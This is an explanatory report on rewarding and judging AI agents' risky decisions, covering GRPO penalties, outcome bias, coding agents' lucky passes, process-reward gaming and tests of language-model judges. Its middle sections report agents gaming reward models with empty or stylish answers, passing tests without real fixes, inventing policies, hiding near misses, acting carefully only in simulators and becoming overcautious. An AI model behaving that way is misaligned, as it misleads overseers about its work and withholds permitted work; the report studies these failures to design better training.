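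The most direct evidence that models can miss the size of a penalty comes from He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. They trained a language model to answer a question only when it was confident enough. The user states a target accuracy p. A correct answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer earns

−p ÷ (1 − p).

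The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point when the target is 50% and 9 points when it is 90%. A model gains on average by answering only if its probability of being right is greater than the target.

When He and colleagues trained a model on these rewards with ordinary GRPO, it declined to answer at about the same rate whatever the target was. Most groups of attempts contained only one or two different rewards. If half the attempts in a group are right and half are wrong, GRPO gives the right ones an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9.

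He and his colleagues then trained a new model without dividing by the standard deviation. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. It had learned to respond to the penalty for a mistake, though its accuracy still fell short of the 90% target.

Without the division, very large penalties can dominate training and make it unstable. He and colleagues dealt with this by gradually shrinking all the rewards for high targets by the same factor. At a target of 90%, a correct answer eventually earned 0.1 and a wrong one −0.9. The ratio between them stayed the same, so the best choice did too, whereas capping only the penalty would have changed that choice.

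Researchers still disagree about the division. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) cites Ge and colleagues (2026), who defend it as a way to adapt the size of each training step, but argues that this defence fails when a tiny additional reward accounts for most of the differences within a group. In the paper's experiments on agents that perform long tasks and rarely succeed, the division was the only difference between catastrophic training runs and harmless ones. A group without a disaster has a similar weakness, because its rewards differ only by the small gain from taking the risk.

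These experiments did not include a rare disaster like the one in the example, but they show that developers cannot assume a large penalty will have a large effect. Before training, developers can calculate the average advantage of a known dangerous action, as in the table above, and check that it is negative.

### When blame after harm makes a system too cautious

If a disaster does only 10 points of harm, the risky action averages 0.99 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89. This is more than the 0.8 from the safe action, so the risk is worth taking. But if a rater deducts those 10 points and then another 20 because the decision now looks foolish, the average falls to 0.69. The agent then learns to choose the safe action and gives up a sensible risk.

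In general, extra blame makes a learner too cautious if

probability of harm × extra blame > average benefit of taking the risk.

Here the average benefit is 0.89 − 0.80 = 0.09, so any extra blame above 9 is enough. The opposite error occurs if the penalty is too small and

probability of harm × missing penalty > average cost of taking the risk.

In the original example, that figure was 0.81. The agent becomes too bold if the penalty is below 19, which is more than 81 points too small.

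Outcome bias therefore does not always affect an agent's risk-taking in the same way. The rater in the previous section who gave 5 after every success and 1 after every disaster was biased against the unlucky, but because the scale was so narrow, the agent could still learn to take terrible risks. The same bias makes the agent too cautious if the rest of the reward already penalizes harm enough.

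Developers can cause this by counting a risk twice. Suppose they deduct 0.1 from every risky attempt for its 1% chance of causing 10 points of harm, and also deduct 10 when the harm occurs. With either deduction alone, the sensible risk would average 0.89 and beat the safe action, but with both it averages 0.79, just below the safe action.

If raters assigned blame only after disasters, GRPO would remove most of the blame's effect by dividing by the standard deviation. But a reward model that scores attempts before anyone knows how they ended can restore that effect, because it may learn the raters' average and take 0.2 off every attempt of this kind, instead of 20 off one in a hundred. The risky action then scores 0.69 every time, and GRPO consistently pushes the agent away from it.

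Shavell's analysis of law predicts similar overcaution. Punitive damages, which exceed the harm, can lead people to take too many precautions and give up worthwhile activities. Under a negligence rule, people may also take excessive care to guard against a mistaken verdict, as in Pelled's model. An AI agent with unpredictable raters might likewise make needless backups or keep asking for permission to guard against a mistaken rating. These predictions come from economic theory, and experiments would be needed to measure the effect in AI training.

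### Coding agents that pass tests by luck

Rewards for passing tests can give full credit to work that succeeded by luck. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AGENTLENS* on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in software projects. They call a run a "Lucky Pass" if its final code passes the tests but the agent followed a poor process, such as repeatedly breaking and repairing the same code, retrying blindly, or not checking the fix.

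The researchers collected 2,614 runs by agents based on eight models. For each task with at least five successful runs, they merged the successful runs into a map of ways to solve it. Their software then scored each run by comparing it with a map built without that run. The score depended on how many of the known steps the agent took, whether it took them in a sensible order, and how often it went backwards. The researchers counted a successful run as lucky if it scored below 47 out of 100.

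Of the 1,136 successful runs on these tasks, 229 (20.2%) were ideal, 785 (69.1%) were solid and 122 (10.7%) were lucky. The lucky ones fell into five categories.

| Category | Runs | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | Kept trying until something worked |
| Incomplete fix | 41 | Fixed part of the problem, and the tests missed the rest |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | Made a quick change and stopped without testing it |
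| Different but valid | 15 | Used a reasonable approach that was not on the map |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Searched at length without a clear plan |

The 15 runs with a valid alternative approach do not belong with the others. Without them, the rate is 9.4%.

The rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its runs, but 18.7% of those passes were lucky, and it produced 17 of the 19 minimal and unverified passes. A developer looking only at pass rates would have missed these differences. Newer models may behave differently.

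Lucky passes are not necessarily reckless. An agent that wanders through a project for 100 steps wastes money but may endanger nothing. The closest parallel to recklessness is changing code without checking it, and 57 of the 122 lucky runs included no checks. How serious that risk is still depends on what the code does and whether someone else will test it.

The classification is also uncertain. Sahoo and colleagues had people check the software's labels for individual steps, but their check doesn't show that engineers would agree about which runs were lucky. In one supposedly successful run, the agent wrote a script to reproduce a bug but never edited the faulty source file. Either the tests passed without a fix or the record is missing the fix, and either possibility makes the result harder to interpret.

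Sahoo and colleagues suggest using their scores to select training examples or as rewards, but they have not yet tested whether this helps. Their results show that rewards based on tests would go to lucky runs, but they don't show how much more common training would make those runs.

Customer-service agents show higher rates of a related problem, in which a run counts as a success despite a violation. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined three models on τ-bench, where agents handle requests for an airline and a shop. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes involved a violation, such as breaking a company rule or inventing a policy. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 perfect-score runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a successor to τ-bench.

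These figures are higher partly because a single violation disqualifies a run. They also include runs in which the agent caused harm that the reward left out, rather than avoiding harm by luck. For example, a customer who receives false information has already been harmed, but the benchmark may check only whether the booking is correct.

### Near misses and the hot stove effect

People also learn the wrong lessons from luck. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) found that when chance helps to prevent a failure, people tend to count the near miss as a success and feel less at risk afterwards. A manager whose project narrowly survives can therefore become more willing to repeat the decision that endangered it.

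An outcome-based reward has the same fault if a near miss and a safe success both receive a reward of 1. Developers who record near misses can give an agent much more to learn from. Suppose an agent's shortcut creates a dangerous situation in 10% of attempts, and one in ten of those situations becomes a disaster. Over 100 attempts, there is a 37% chance that no disaster occurs, but at least one dangerous situation is almost certain. Deducting 10 points for every dangerous situation has the same average effect as deducting 100 for every disaster, but the agent receives the penalty ten times as often.

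The agent then has a reason to hide near misses, which are easier to hide than disasters because nothing has visibly gone wrong. A separate program should therefore detect them, for example by checking whether a working backup existed when the agent deleted a file.

Bad luck, by contrast, can stop people from trying something again. Mark Twain remarked that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) uses this "hot stove effect" to offer another explanation for why people and organisations avoid risk. Even without a general dislike of risk, they may give something up after an early bad result and so never find out that it was better than it seemed.

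If an agent takes the sensible risk ten times, it has a 9.6% chance of at least one disaster. A single disaster makes its average over those attempts (9 × 1 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.1, although the risk's true average is 0.89. If the agent then always chooses the safe action, it will never correct its estimate. An agent that had no disasters in ten attempts has a slightly high estimate, but it keeps taking the risk and corrects the estimate as disasters occur.

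Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* describes this asymmetry in general terms. Learners correct their overestimates but keep their underestimates, and a bias can remain even if they choose a disappointing option less often rather than abandoning it. This matters for reinforcement learning, which usually makes an action less likely after a bad result without ruling it out.

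Developers can reduce the hot stove effect by making the agent keep trying the action in a simulator, where disasters are harmless. The opposite error, underestimating a risk, is more dangerous outside the simulator. An agent that was lucky throughout training will keep taking a bad risk after release until a real disaster corrects its estimate.

### Rewarding the process

Process-based rewards seem to solve the problem of luck, because a sound step earns the same score regardless of how the attempt ends. Early work by Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023 was expensive because it relied on people to check each step of a mathematical solution.

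Newer methods need far less human work. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model checks each step of a solution and then judges whether the final answer is right. Training rewards only that final judgment, but the judgment is more likely to be correct when the model checks the steps well. Trained with about 3,200 labelled solutions, the model scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning. This was higher than the scores of larger models prompted to act as judges, such as GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, but lower than o1-mini's.

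This shortcut suits mathematics, where sound reasoning leads to a correct answer, but a sound risk can still end in disaster. A model that learned to check decisions by predicting their outcomes might fault a careful migration because of an undetectable hardware failure, unless it had seen enough similar cases to learn to treat such failures as bad luck.

Process rewards are also easy to game. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small model to score highly on reward models that grade each step of a mathematical solution. The trained model earned scores above 0.9 out of 1 while getting fewer than 4% of the problems right. About 43% of the improvement in score came from changes in style. Training with one reward model led to elaborate but faulty reasoning, while training with another led to very short answers with too little content to include mistakes.

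The second result matters to anyone who scores caution, because an agent that loses points for careless steps can avoid the penalty by doing no useful work. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise reports that a model learned to produce empty or nonsensical answers that its reward model rated highly. In *ScalePRM* (2025), process-aware rewards produced better results than rewards for correct final answers, but only with strict rules on answer format. Without those rules, models learned to attach unrelated problems they could already solve.

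*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that outcome rewards are harder to game when someone can check the result reliably. *VeriGate* (2026) therefore combines step-level scores with a verifier. For risky decisions, a verifier that checks only the final result would make the reward depend on luck again, because a sound decision that ended badly would earn nothing for its sound steps. Developers could instead verify facts settled before the outcome, such as whether the agent restored a test file from the backup.

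### Charging for estimated risk

Another remedy is to subtract the expected harm from the reward for every risky attempt, whether or not the harm occurs. In the original example, each risky attempt would then score −0.01 and each safe one 0.8. A group of four risky and four safe attempts has an average score of 0.395 and a standard deviation of 0.405. GRPO gives every risky attempt an advantage of −1 and every safe one +1, so dividing by the standard deviation no longer reverses the signal.

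Shavell similarly points out that if everyone who caused an accident paid damages equal to the average harm of such accidents, instead of the actual harm, people would still have the right incentive to be careful. Charging for risk goes further, because people would pay even when no accident happened.

Penalizing an agent for taking risks requires an estimate of those risks. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a system that monitors agents and predicts both whether an action would immediately cause a hazard and whether the actions so far are building up a longer-term risk. The system is a guardrail for agents at work, but developers could use similar predictions to penalize risk during training. Predicting longer-term risk would make it harder for an agent to avoid the penalty by splitting a dangerous operation into small steps that each look harmless.

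An agent could still look for actions whose danger the estimator underestimates, much as Tiwari and colleagues' model found reasoning that its reward models scored too highly. If the penalty depends only on what the agent has read, the agent could also reduce it by avoiding information about dangers, for example by never opening the manual. The estimate should therefore include anything the agent could easily have checked, so that negligence is penalized as much as recklessness.

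Developers might ask the agent to estimate the risk, but if a lower estimate means a lower penalty, the agent has a reason to understate it. They can instead reward the estimate for accuracy, using a formula that gives the highest average reward for an honest probability. But Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that GRPO can still produce poorly calibrated probabilities when it is used to train models to predict events that depend partly on chance.

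In the simplest experiment, a model had to choose a probability between 1% and 99% for each type of event. After training with GRPO, it gave 1% to every type with a true probability below 50%, and 99% to every type above 50%. Such a model would rate a 30% risk of disaster at 1%, and a charge based on that estimate would be 30 times too small.

Bereket and Leskovec then trained a language model to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell. With GRPO, its predictions differed from the actual frequencies by 29 percentage points on average. When they removed the division by the standard deviation, the difference was about 4 points. The two versions were about equally good at predicting which result was more likely, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the problem. A developer who wants to penalize risk needs to test whether events to which the model assigns a 1%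 probability happen about 1% of the time.

### Replaying the same decision

Developers can also measure the risk by running the same action many times in a simulator and rewarding its average result. If the disaster is rare, this takes many replays. With 100 replays, the original risky action would look better than the safe one 37% of the time. With 1,000, it would look better about 0.05% of the time.

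Researchers already do something similar with mathematical reasoning. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes how Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method, replaced human checks with Monte Carlo estimation, in which a computer completes a solution many times from a given step and counts how often the final answer is right. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* warns that this takes a lot of computation and that the resulting score can fail to reflect whether the step itself was correct.

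For example, a skilled agent might delete the wrong file and then recover it in nearly every replay. The average result would look good because the agent is good at repairs, even though deleting the file was a mistake. Developers can separate the risk of the deletion from the agent's skill at repairs by also replaying the deletion with recovery made impossible, if that could happen on a real system.

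Agents can also exploit a simulator's faults. Cao and colleagues found that faults in τ-bench's simulated customers sometimes produced accidental successes. Repeating a faulty simulation makes the wrong answer look more certain. An agent that can tell the simulator from a real system could also learn to be careful only in the simulator. Developers can vary the simulated conditions and compare the predicted rate of harm with the rate in real use, but for the rarest disasters they may have no real cases to compare.

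## Testing people and language models for outcome bias

An organisation can test its reviewers or automated judges for outcome bias by giving them the same decision with different endings. In this matched-outcome test, a consistent difference in ratings must come from the ending, because everything else is the same. A recent test of this kind on language models found only small shifts in their probability estimates, but it did not measure judgements of recklessness or blame. Judges that see only the end result have a bigger problem, because they often cannot tell careful work from careless work that turned out well.

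### Preparing the record

One example is the AI agent that started moving a company's customer records without testing the backup. To find out whether the company's raters judge such decisions fairly, testers would cut off the log of the agent's actions at the command that starts the migration, then attach different endings to copies of the log.

The record has to come from documents that existed before anybody knew the result. Deleting the last page of an incident report isn't enough, because its author already knew the result when deciding what to include. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) measured how much texts written with hindsight reveal. Four language models read descriptions of 1,053 emergency patients and chose each patient's diagnosis from 50 groups. They were right 25.4% of the time when the text relied on notes from the patient's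 arrival and earlier medical history. Accuracy rose to 39.7% with a summary of the kind that benchmarks use, which a language model had written from the later hospital record, and to 45.3% with the history from the discharge summary.

Deleting the names of diagnoses did not narrow these gaps. The later texts also contained other clues, such as the medical term for black stools, which suggest internal bleeding. Some of the extra information may be fair to use, because doctors learn things at the bedside that the arrival notes leave out. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. Testers can avoid the problem by assembling the record from the original logs, emails and files.

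They should also remove labels that reveal the result, such as a folder name containing the word "incident". Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave language-model judges tools to check an agent's work, then added a false note that an expert had already judged the run a failure or a success. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly and then failed the run anyway. The experiment did not measure outcome bias, because the note stated a verdict rather than a harmful outcome, but a stray label in a record could mislead a judge in the same way.

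The record should be about as long as the ones reviewers see at work. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care*, a study of physicians, acknowledges that its short case descriptions may have led it to underestimate both outcome and hindsight bias. A longer record gives reviewers more places to look for signs of the bad result.

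### Writing the endings

The migration test needs three endings, plus a version that stops at the decision.

| Version | What the judge reads after the agent's command |
|---|---|
| Harmful | The migration failed, and the company lost data worth $500,000. |
| Neutral | An engineer stopped the migration before it had moved any data, because another team needed the server. |
| Good | The migration succeeded, and the company kept all its data. |
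| No ending | Nothing. |

The version without an ending shows how people rate the decision when they don't know the outcome. Testers can then see whether the harmful ending makes ratings harsher, the good ending makes them more generous, or both. The neutral ending shows whether ratings change simply because the story has an ending.

In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (2022), Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues used a similar design with doctors in England and Wales. They wrote three versions of a real case from a published homicide investigation. One ended in a suicide, one in a homicide and one with no adverse incident.

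The most common fault is an ending that reveals a new cause. If the migration in the harmful version fails because of a bug described in the software's manual, judges learn that the agent missed a warning, and they are right to lower their ratings. A phrase such as "as the engineers had feared" has the same effect. The harmful ending should describe the loss without explaining it, and the good ending should not praise the agent's skill.

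Even an outcome reported without further detail can be fair evidence about the risk if the record leaves that risk unclear. Testers can control for this by repeating the test with a credible estimate of the risk in every version. If judges then agree about the risk but still rate the decision as less justified after the failure, uncertainty about the risk cannot explain the difference.

Another method is to give the better odds to the decision that ends badly. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes the heart operation case in this form. In the wording listed in the dataset, the operation kills 8% of patients in the version where the patient survives, but only 2% in the version where he dies. Anyone who went by the odds would have rated the second decision higher. On a scale from −3 to 3, people instead gave the safer operation that failed an average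 of 0.88, compared with 1.66 for the riskier one that succeeded. In a later wave of the survey, the same averages were 1.04 and 1.64. A bias found this way is strong evidence, but the method can miss a weak bias because the odds pull ratings in the opposite direction.

### Assigning the judges

Testers should assign people to versions at random, and nobody should see two versions of the same record. Leaving time between versions does not reliably stop the first from affecting judgments of the second. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people estimated the probability of events both taking the result into account (hindsight judgments) and disregarding it (foresight judgments), in one order or the other. Two weeks later, they all answered as if they did not know the result. Those who had made hindsight judgments last in the first session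 gave the true outcome an average probability of 63%, compared with 54% for those who had made foresight judgments last.

People should also answer alone, because in a group one persuasive person can influence everyone else. Hadjioannou and colleagues used focus groups, which are good for learning how doctors reason about a case but don't produce independent ratings.

A language model can judge every version, as long as each one is in a separate conversation and the model has no memory of the others. Putting both the failed and the successful migration in one prompt would reveal that only luck separates them, and the model would not have that information in real use.

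#### How many judges

A test needs enough judges to detect the effect it is looking for. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as they expect. When comparing two groups of people, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 16 ÷ d²,

where d is the effect size. For an effect of 0.61, the size that Kneer and Skoczeń found for negligence, each group needs about 43 people. For 0.33, the size they found for recklessness, each group needs roughly 145. Their own experiment had about 85 people per group, which gave it only about a 57% chance of detecting an effect of 0.33. Since effects in published studies are often overestimates, a cautious tester might plan for 0.2, which takes 400 people per group.

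Testing all four versions with 145 people each would take 580 reviewers, more than most organisations have. They could start with only the harmful and good endings. They could also give each reviewer several different records, each with a randomly chosen ending. With two endings, 30 reviewers rating ten records each would produce about 150 ratings per ending. The analysis has to allow for some reviewers being stricter than others. Reviewers may also guess what the test is about if half their records end in harm.

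Records are the scarce resource in testing language models. Running a model 1,000 times on the migration record gives a precise result for that record but provides little information about others. The same model rates both endings of each record, so testers can compare the ratings record by record. They then need about 8 ÷ d² records, where d is the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Detecting a d of 0.33 takes about 73 records.

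### Asking about each judgment separately

A finding of recklessness combines several judgments, and the outcome may affect only some of them. The two-stage rating form for AI agents has separate questions about probability, justification and awareness. For a matched-outcome test, testers should add a question about how blameworthy the decision is. To test for negligence, they would also ask whether the agent should have been aware of the risk.

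Combining the answers into one score can hide an effect, because different judgments can move in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated results as 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable after learning them, but their memories of what they had expected moved 7.2 points towards the actual result.

Testers also need to watch for overcorrection, where judges try so hard to ignore a failure that they become too lenient. As with Conklin's warning about hindsight, testers can detect this only by comparing the judges with people who aren't told the outcome. The average can hide the problem if half the judges overcorrect and the other half show the usual bias, so it helps to compare the spread of ratings in each group.

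### Hindsight in language models

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 language models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias. For each bias, they wrote two versions of a management decision that differed in the part meant to trigger the bias, and gave the model each version in a separate call. They varied the details across 200 situations, such as a manager deciding whether to go ahead with a drug trial. They found each of the 30 biases in at least some of the models, but those models are now well out of date.

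*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) examined hindsight in newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test used 90 descriptions of everyday situations, each with two possible results. Such an item might describe someone who leaves a window open during a storm, with a wet carpet as one result. The models estimated the probability of each result under four conditions.

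| Condition | What the model learned | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Only the situation | Estimate how likely the result is |
| Set aside | The result happened | Set the result aside and reconstruct a prediction from the situation alone |
| No instruction | The result happened | Reconstruct a prediction, with no instruction to set the result aside |
| Confirmation | The result happened | Answer the foresight question again, to which the right answer is now 100% |

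Jhang ran the main hindsight comparison on GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Gemini tested at both low and high reasoning settings. When told to ignore the result, all four configurations gave slightly lower probabilities than they had in foresight. Gemini's average drop was 1.9 points at the low setting and 4.0 at the high one. People in Fischhoff's second experiment, who also had to answer as if they did not know the result, gave probabilities that were too high.

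The models may have overcorrected, but Jhang does not claim to know the cause. The items were public, so they could have been in the models' training data, and the wording of the retrospective question may have lowered the estimates by itself.

Dropping the instruction to set the result aside raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.93 points and those of Gemini with the high setting by 0.85, but the estimates given with the instruction were too low. Jhang's figures imply that Sonnet's average without the instruction was at most about two points above its foresight average, and possibly not above it at all. Gemini's average was still about three points below its foresight average. Before collecting the data, Jhang had chosen five points as the smallest difference of practical interest, and none of these average shifts reached it.

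The format of the answer mattered about as much as the instruction. When Gemini with the high setting had to give five weighted estimates instead of one, its average in the "set aside" condition went from 4.0 points below foresight to 0.5 above. In the confirmation condition, the same change increased gpt-oss-120b's error by about ten points. A company that tests a language-model judge should therefore use the same prompt and answer format as in its real reviews, and keep both the same for every ending.

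Results from medicine are less reassuring. In *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning*, Matsuura and colleagues (2026) examined how models judge patients' timelines when given later data. According to Jhang, the models' judgments shifted in ways consistent with hindsight bias. The difference might be because a clinical timeline contains many more details to reinterpret than a short description of an everyday event.

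These studies concern probabilities and similar estimates, not judgments of recklessness. A model could do well on them and still show outcome bias, or conclude too readily that an agent knew about the danger.

#### Blame

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) examines blame but does not test for outcome bias. It measured how often models changed their verdicts when a story's content or wording changed, for example when the narrator sounded more self-critical. Verdicts that blamed only the other person changed 8.9% of the time, compared with 54.0% for verdicts that nobody was at fault.

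Since blame verdicts can be this unstable, a matched-outcome test for blame needs a control in which testers change something irrelevant, such as the company's name. If changing the name flips 10% of a model's verdicts and a harmful ending flips 12%, the outcome has had little effect. If the harmful ending flips 40%, mostly towards blame, the outcome has clearly affected the model's verdicts. Testers should also run each version several times, because a model can give different verdicts on identical text.

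### Checking that a judge notices the decision

A judge that gave every decision the same score would show no outcome effect, but it would be useless. Testers therefore have to check that the ratings respond to what the agent did. Mohammadi (2026) developed a way to measure this in *trajectory-judge*, using 400 runs from a simulated customer-support desk.

The agent at this desk had to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and check whether the customer was eligible before paying a refund or passing the case on. A script produced correct runs, and a program made copies with one fault each. The final set contained 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, with six types of fault. In one type, the agent paid a refund without checking eligibility. If the customer happened to be eligible for a full refund, this careless decision still led to the correct amount and reply.

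One judge, a 14-billion-parameter language model called Qwen2.5, received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left the reply identical to the one from a clean run, so the judge could not have detected them. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but flagged the matching clean runs just as often.

Mohammadi's measure, paired discrimination, exposes this:

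paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching clean runs flagged.

A judge that flags 76% of the faulty runs and 76% of the clean runs they came from has a paired discrimination of zero. A perfect judge scores 1. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a smaller model, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it caught 99% of the faults but had a paired discrimination of about zero.

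The apparent success rate varied between types of fault because the Qwen judge flagged some kinds of request much more often than others, even when the run was clean. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs with a full refund, but none of 50 clean runs in which the agent had passed on certain other kinds of case. Faults that the program could plant only in refund cases therefore seemed easier to catch.

When the same model received every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. In a follow-up, Mohammadi separated the effect of the information the judge received from the effect of its assigned task.

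| What the judge saw | What it had to do | Paired discrimination when the reply was unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | About 0 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0.69 |
| Every step | Check each step | 1.00 |

Showing the judge the steps made the most difference, but the instructions mattered too. A judge with the full record may still overlook a careless decision if its instructions are only to check whether the customer got a good answer.

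In another type of fault, the agent ended its reply with one of four invented statements, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The step-checking judge missed most of these. It caught one statement all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

Both models were small, and larger ones may do better, but the result of zero does not depend on size, because no judge can find a fault that is absent from everything it reads. The perfect score may not carry over to real work. With only 100 clean runs, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs contained a fault, nearly half of the judge's flags could be wrong. The planted faults were also simpler than real ones. When Mohammadi had a language model run the support desk for 60 cases, automatic checks found problems in 13, and the step-checking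 judge flagged only six of those.

One experiment can easily combine a matched-outcome test, which keeps the decision the same and changes the ending, with paired discrimination, which changes the decision. For the migration, testers would write a second record in which the agent makes a new backup and confirms that it can restore the data, then attach the same endings to it. A good judge would rate the careful agent much higher than the careless one after every ending, and rate each agent about the same whether its migration succeeded or failed. A judge that relied on the final result would rate the two agents about the same when their migrations ended the same way, and rate each agent much higher after a success than after a failure. It would miss carelessness that happened to turn out well, just as tests miss a coding agent's mistakes when it passes them by luck.

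### Deciding whether to change the procedure

Before seeing the results, testers should decide how large a difference would matter, based on how the organisation uses the ratings. In the drawbridge trial, a four-point rise in the average probability estimate mattered because it took the average above the 10% threshold, but a rise from 30% to 34% would not have mattered.

Outcome bias affects AI training more when raters see only the failures. Suppose a decision has a 2% chance of failing, and raters score it one point lower on a five-point scale when it does. If they rate every attempt, the bias lowers the decision's average score by only 0.02 points. If the company sends them only the failures, the bias lowers the average by a full point, and the agent may learn to avoid a sensible risk.

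With 145 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for an effect size extends about 0.23 in each direction. If the measured effect on awareness is 0.33, the true effect is probably between 0.10 and 0.56, so there is good evidence of a problem, though it may be a small one. If the measured effect is 0.05, the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.28. An effect of 0.28 could still change verdicts in close cases, so the organisation needs to test more judges before it can rule out a bias that large.

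Once a difference is large enough to matter, the pattern of ratings suggests what to change.

| Pattern | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Probability is higher after harm | Hindsight bias, or real doubt about the risk | Give judges an independent estimate made without knowledge of the result |
| Awareness is higher after harm | Judges infer knowledge from the result | Require a document or log entry from before the decision for every finding of awareness |
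| Probability is the same, but justification is lower after harm | Outcome bias | Hide the outcome until judges have committed to a score |
| Only blame is higher after harm | A reaction to the harm itself | Leave blame out of the score for the decision |
| Ratings are more lenient after harm than with no ending | Overcorrection | Remove the warning about hindsight, and hide the outcome instead |
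| Careful and careless decisions get similar ratings | The judge is not assessing the decision | Show the judge every step and ask about each one, or use a different judge |

If several patterns appear together, hiding the outcome is the best first change, because it deals with every problem in the table except the last. If the outcome can't be hidden, the organisation should make one change at a time and test again after each, because a change that corrects one rating can distort another. Each test should use new records, since judges may remember the old ones.

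Language-model judges need retesting even if the procedure hasn't changed. Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge two months later with the same model and essentially the same prompt, but with a newer version of the software that runs the model. The share of unchanged-reply faults the judge flagged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, and its paired discrimination was still zero.
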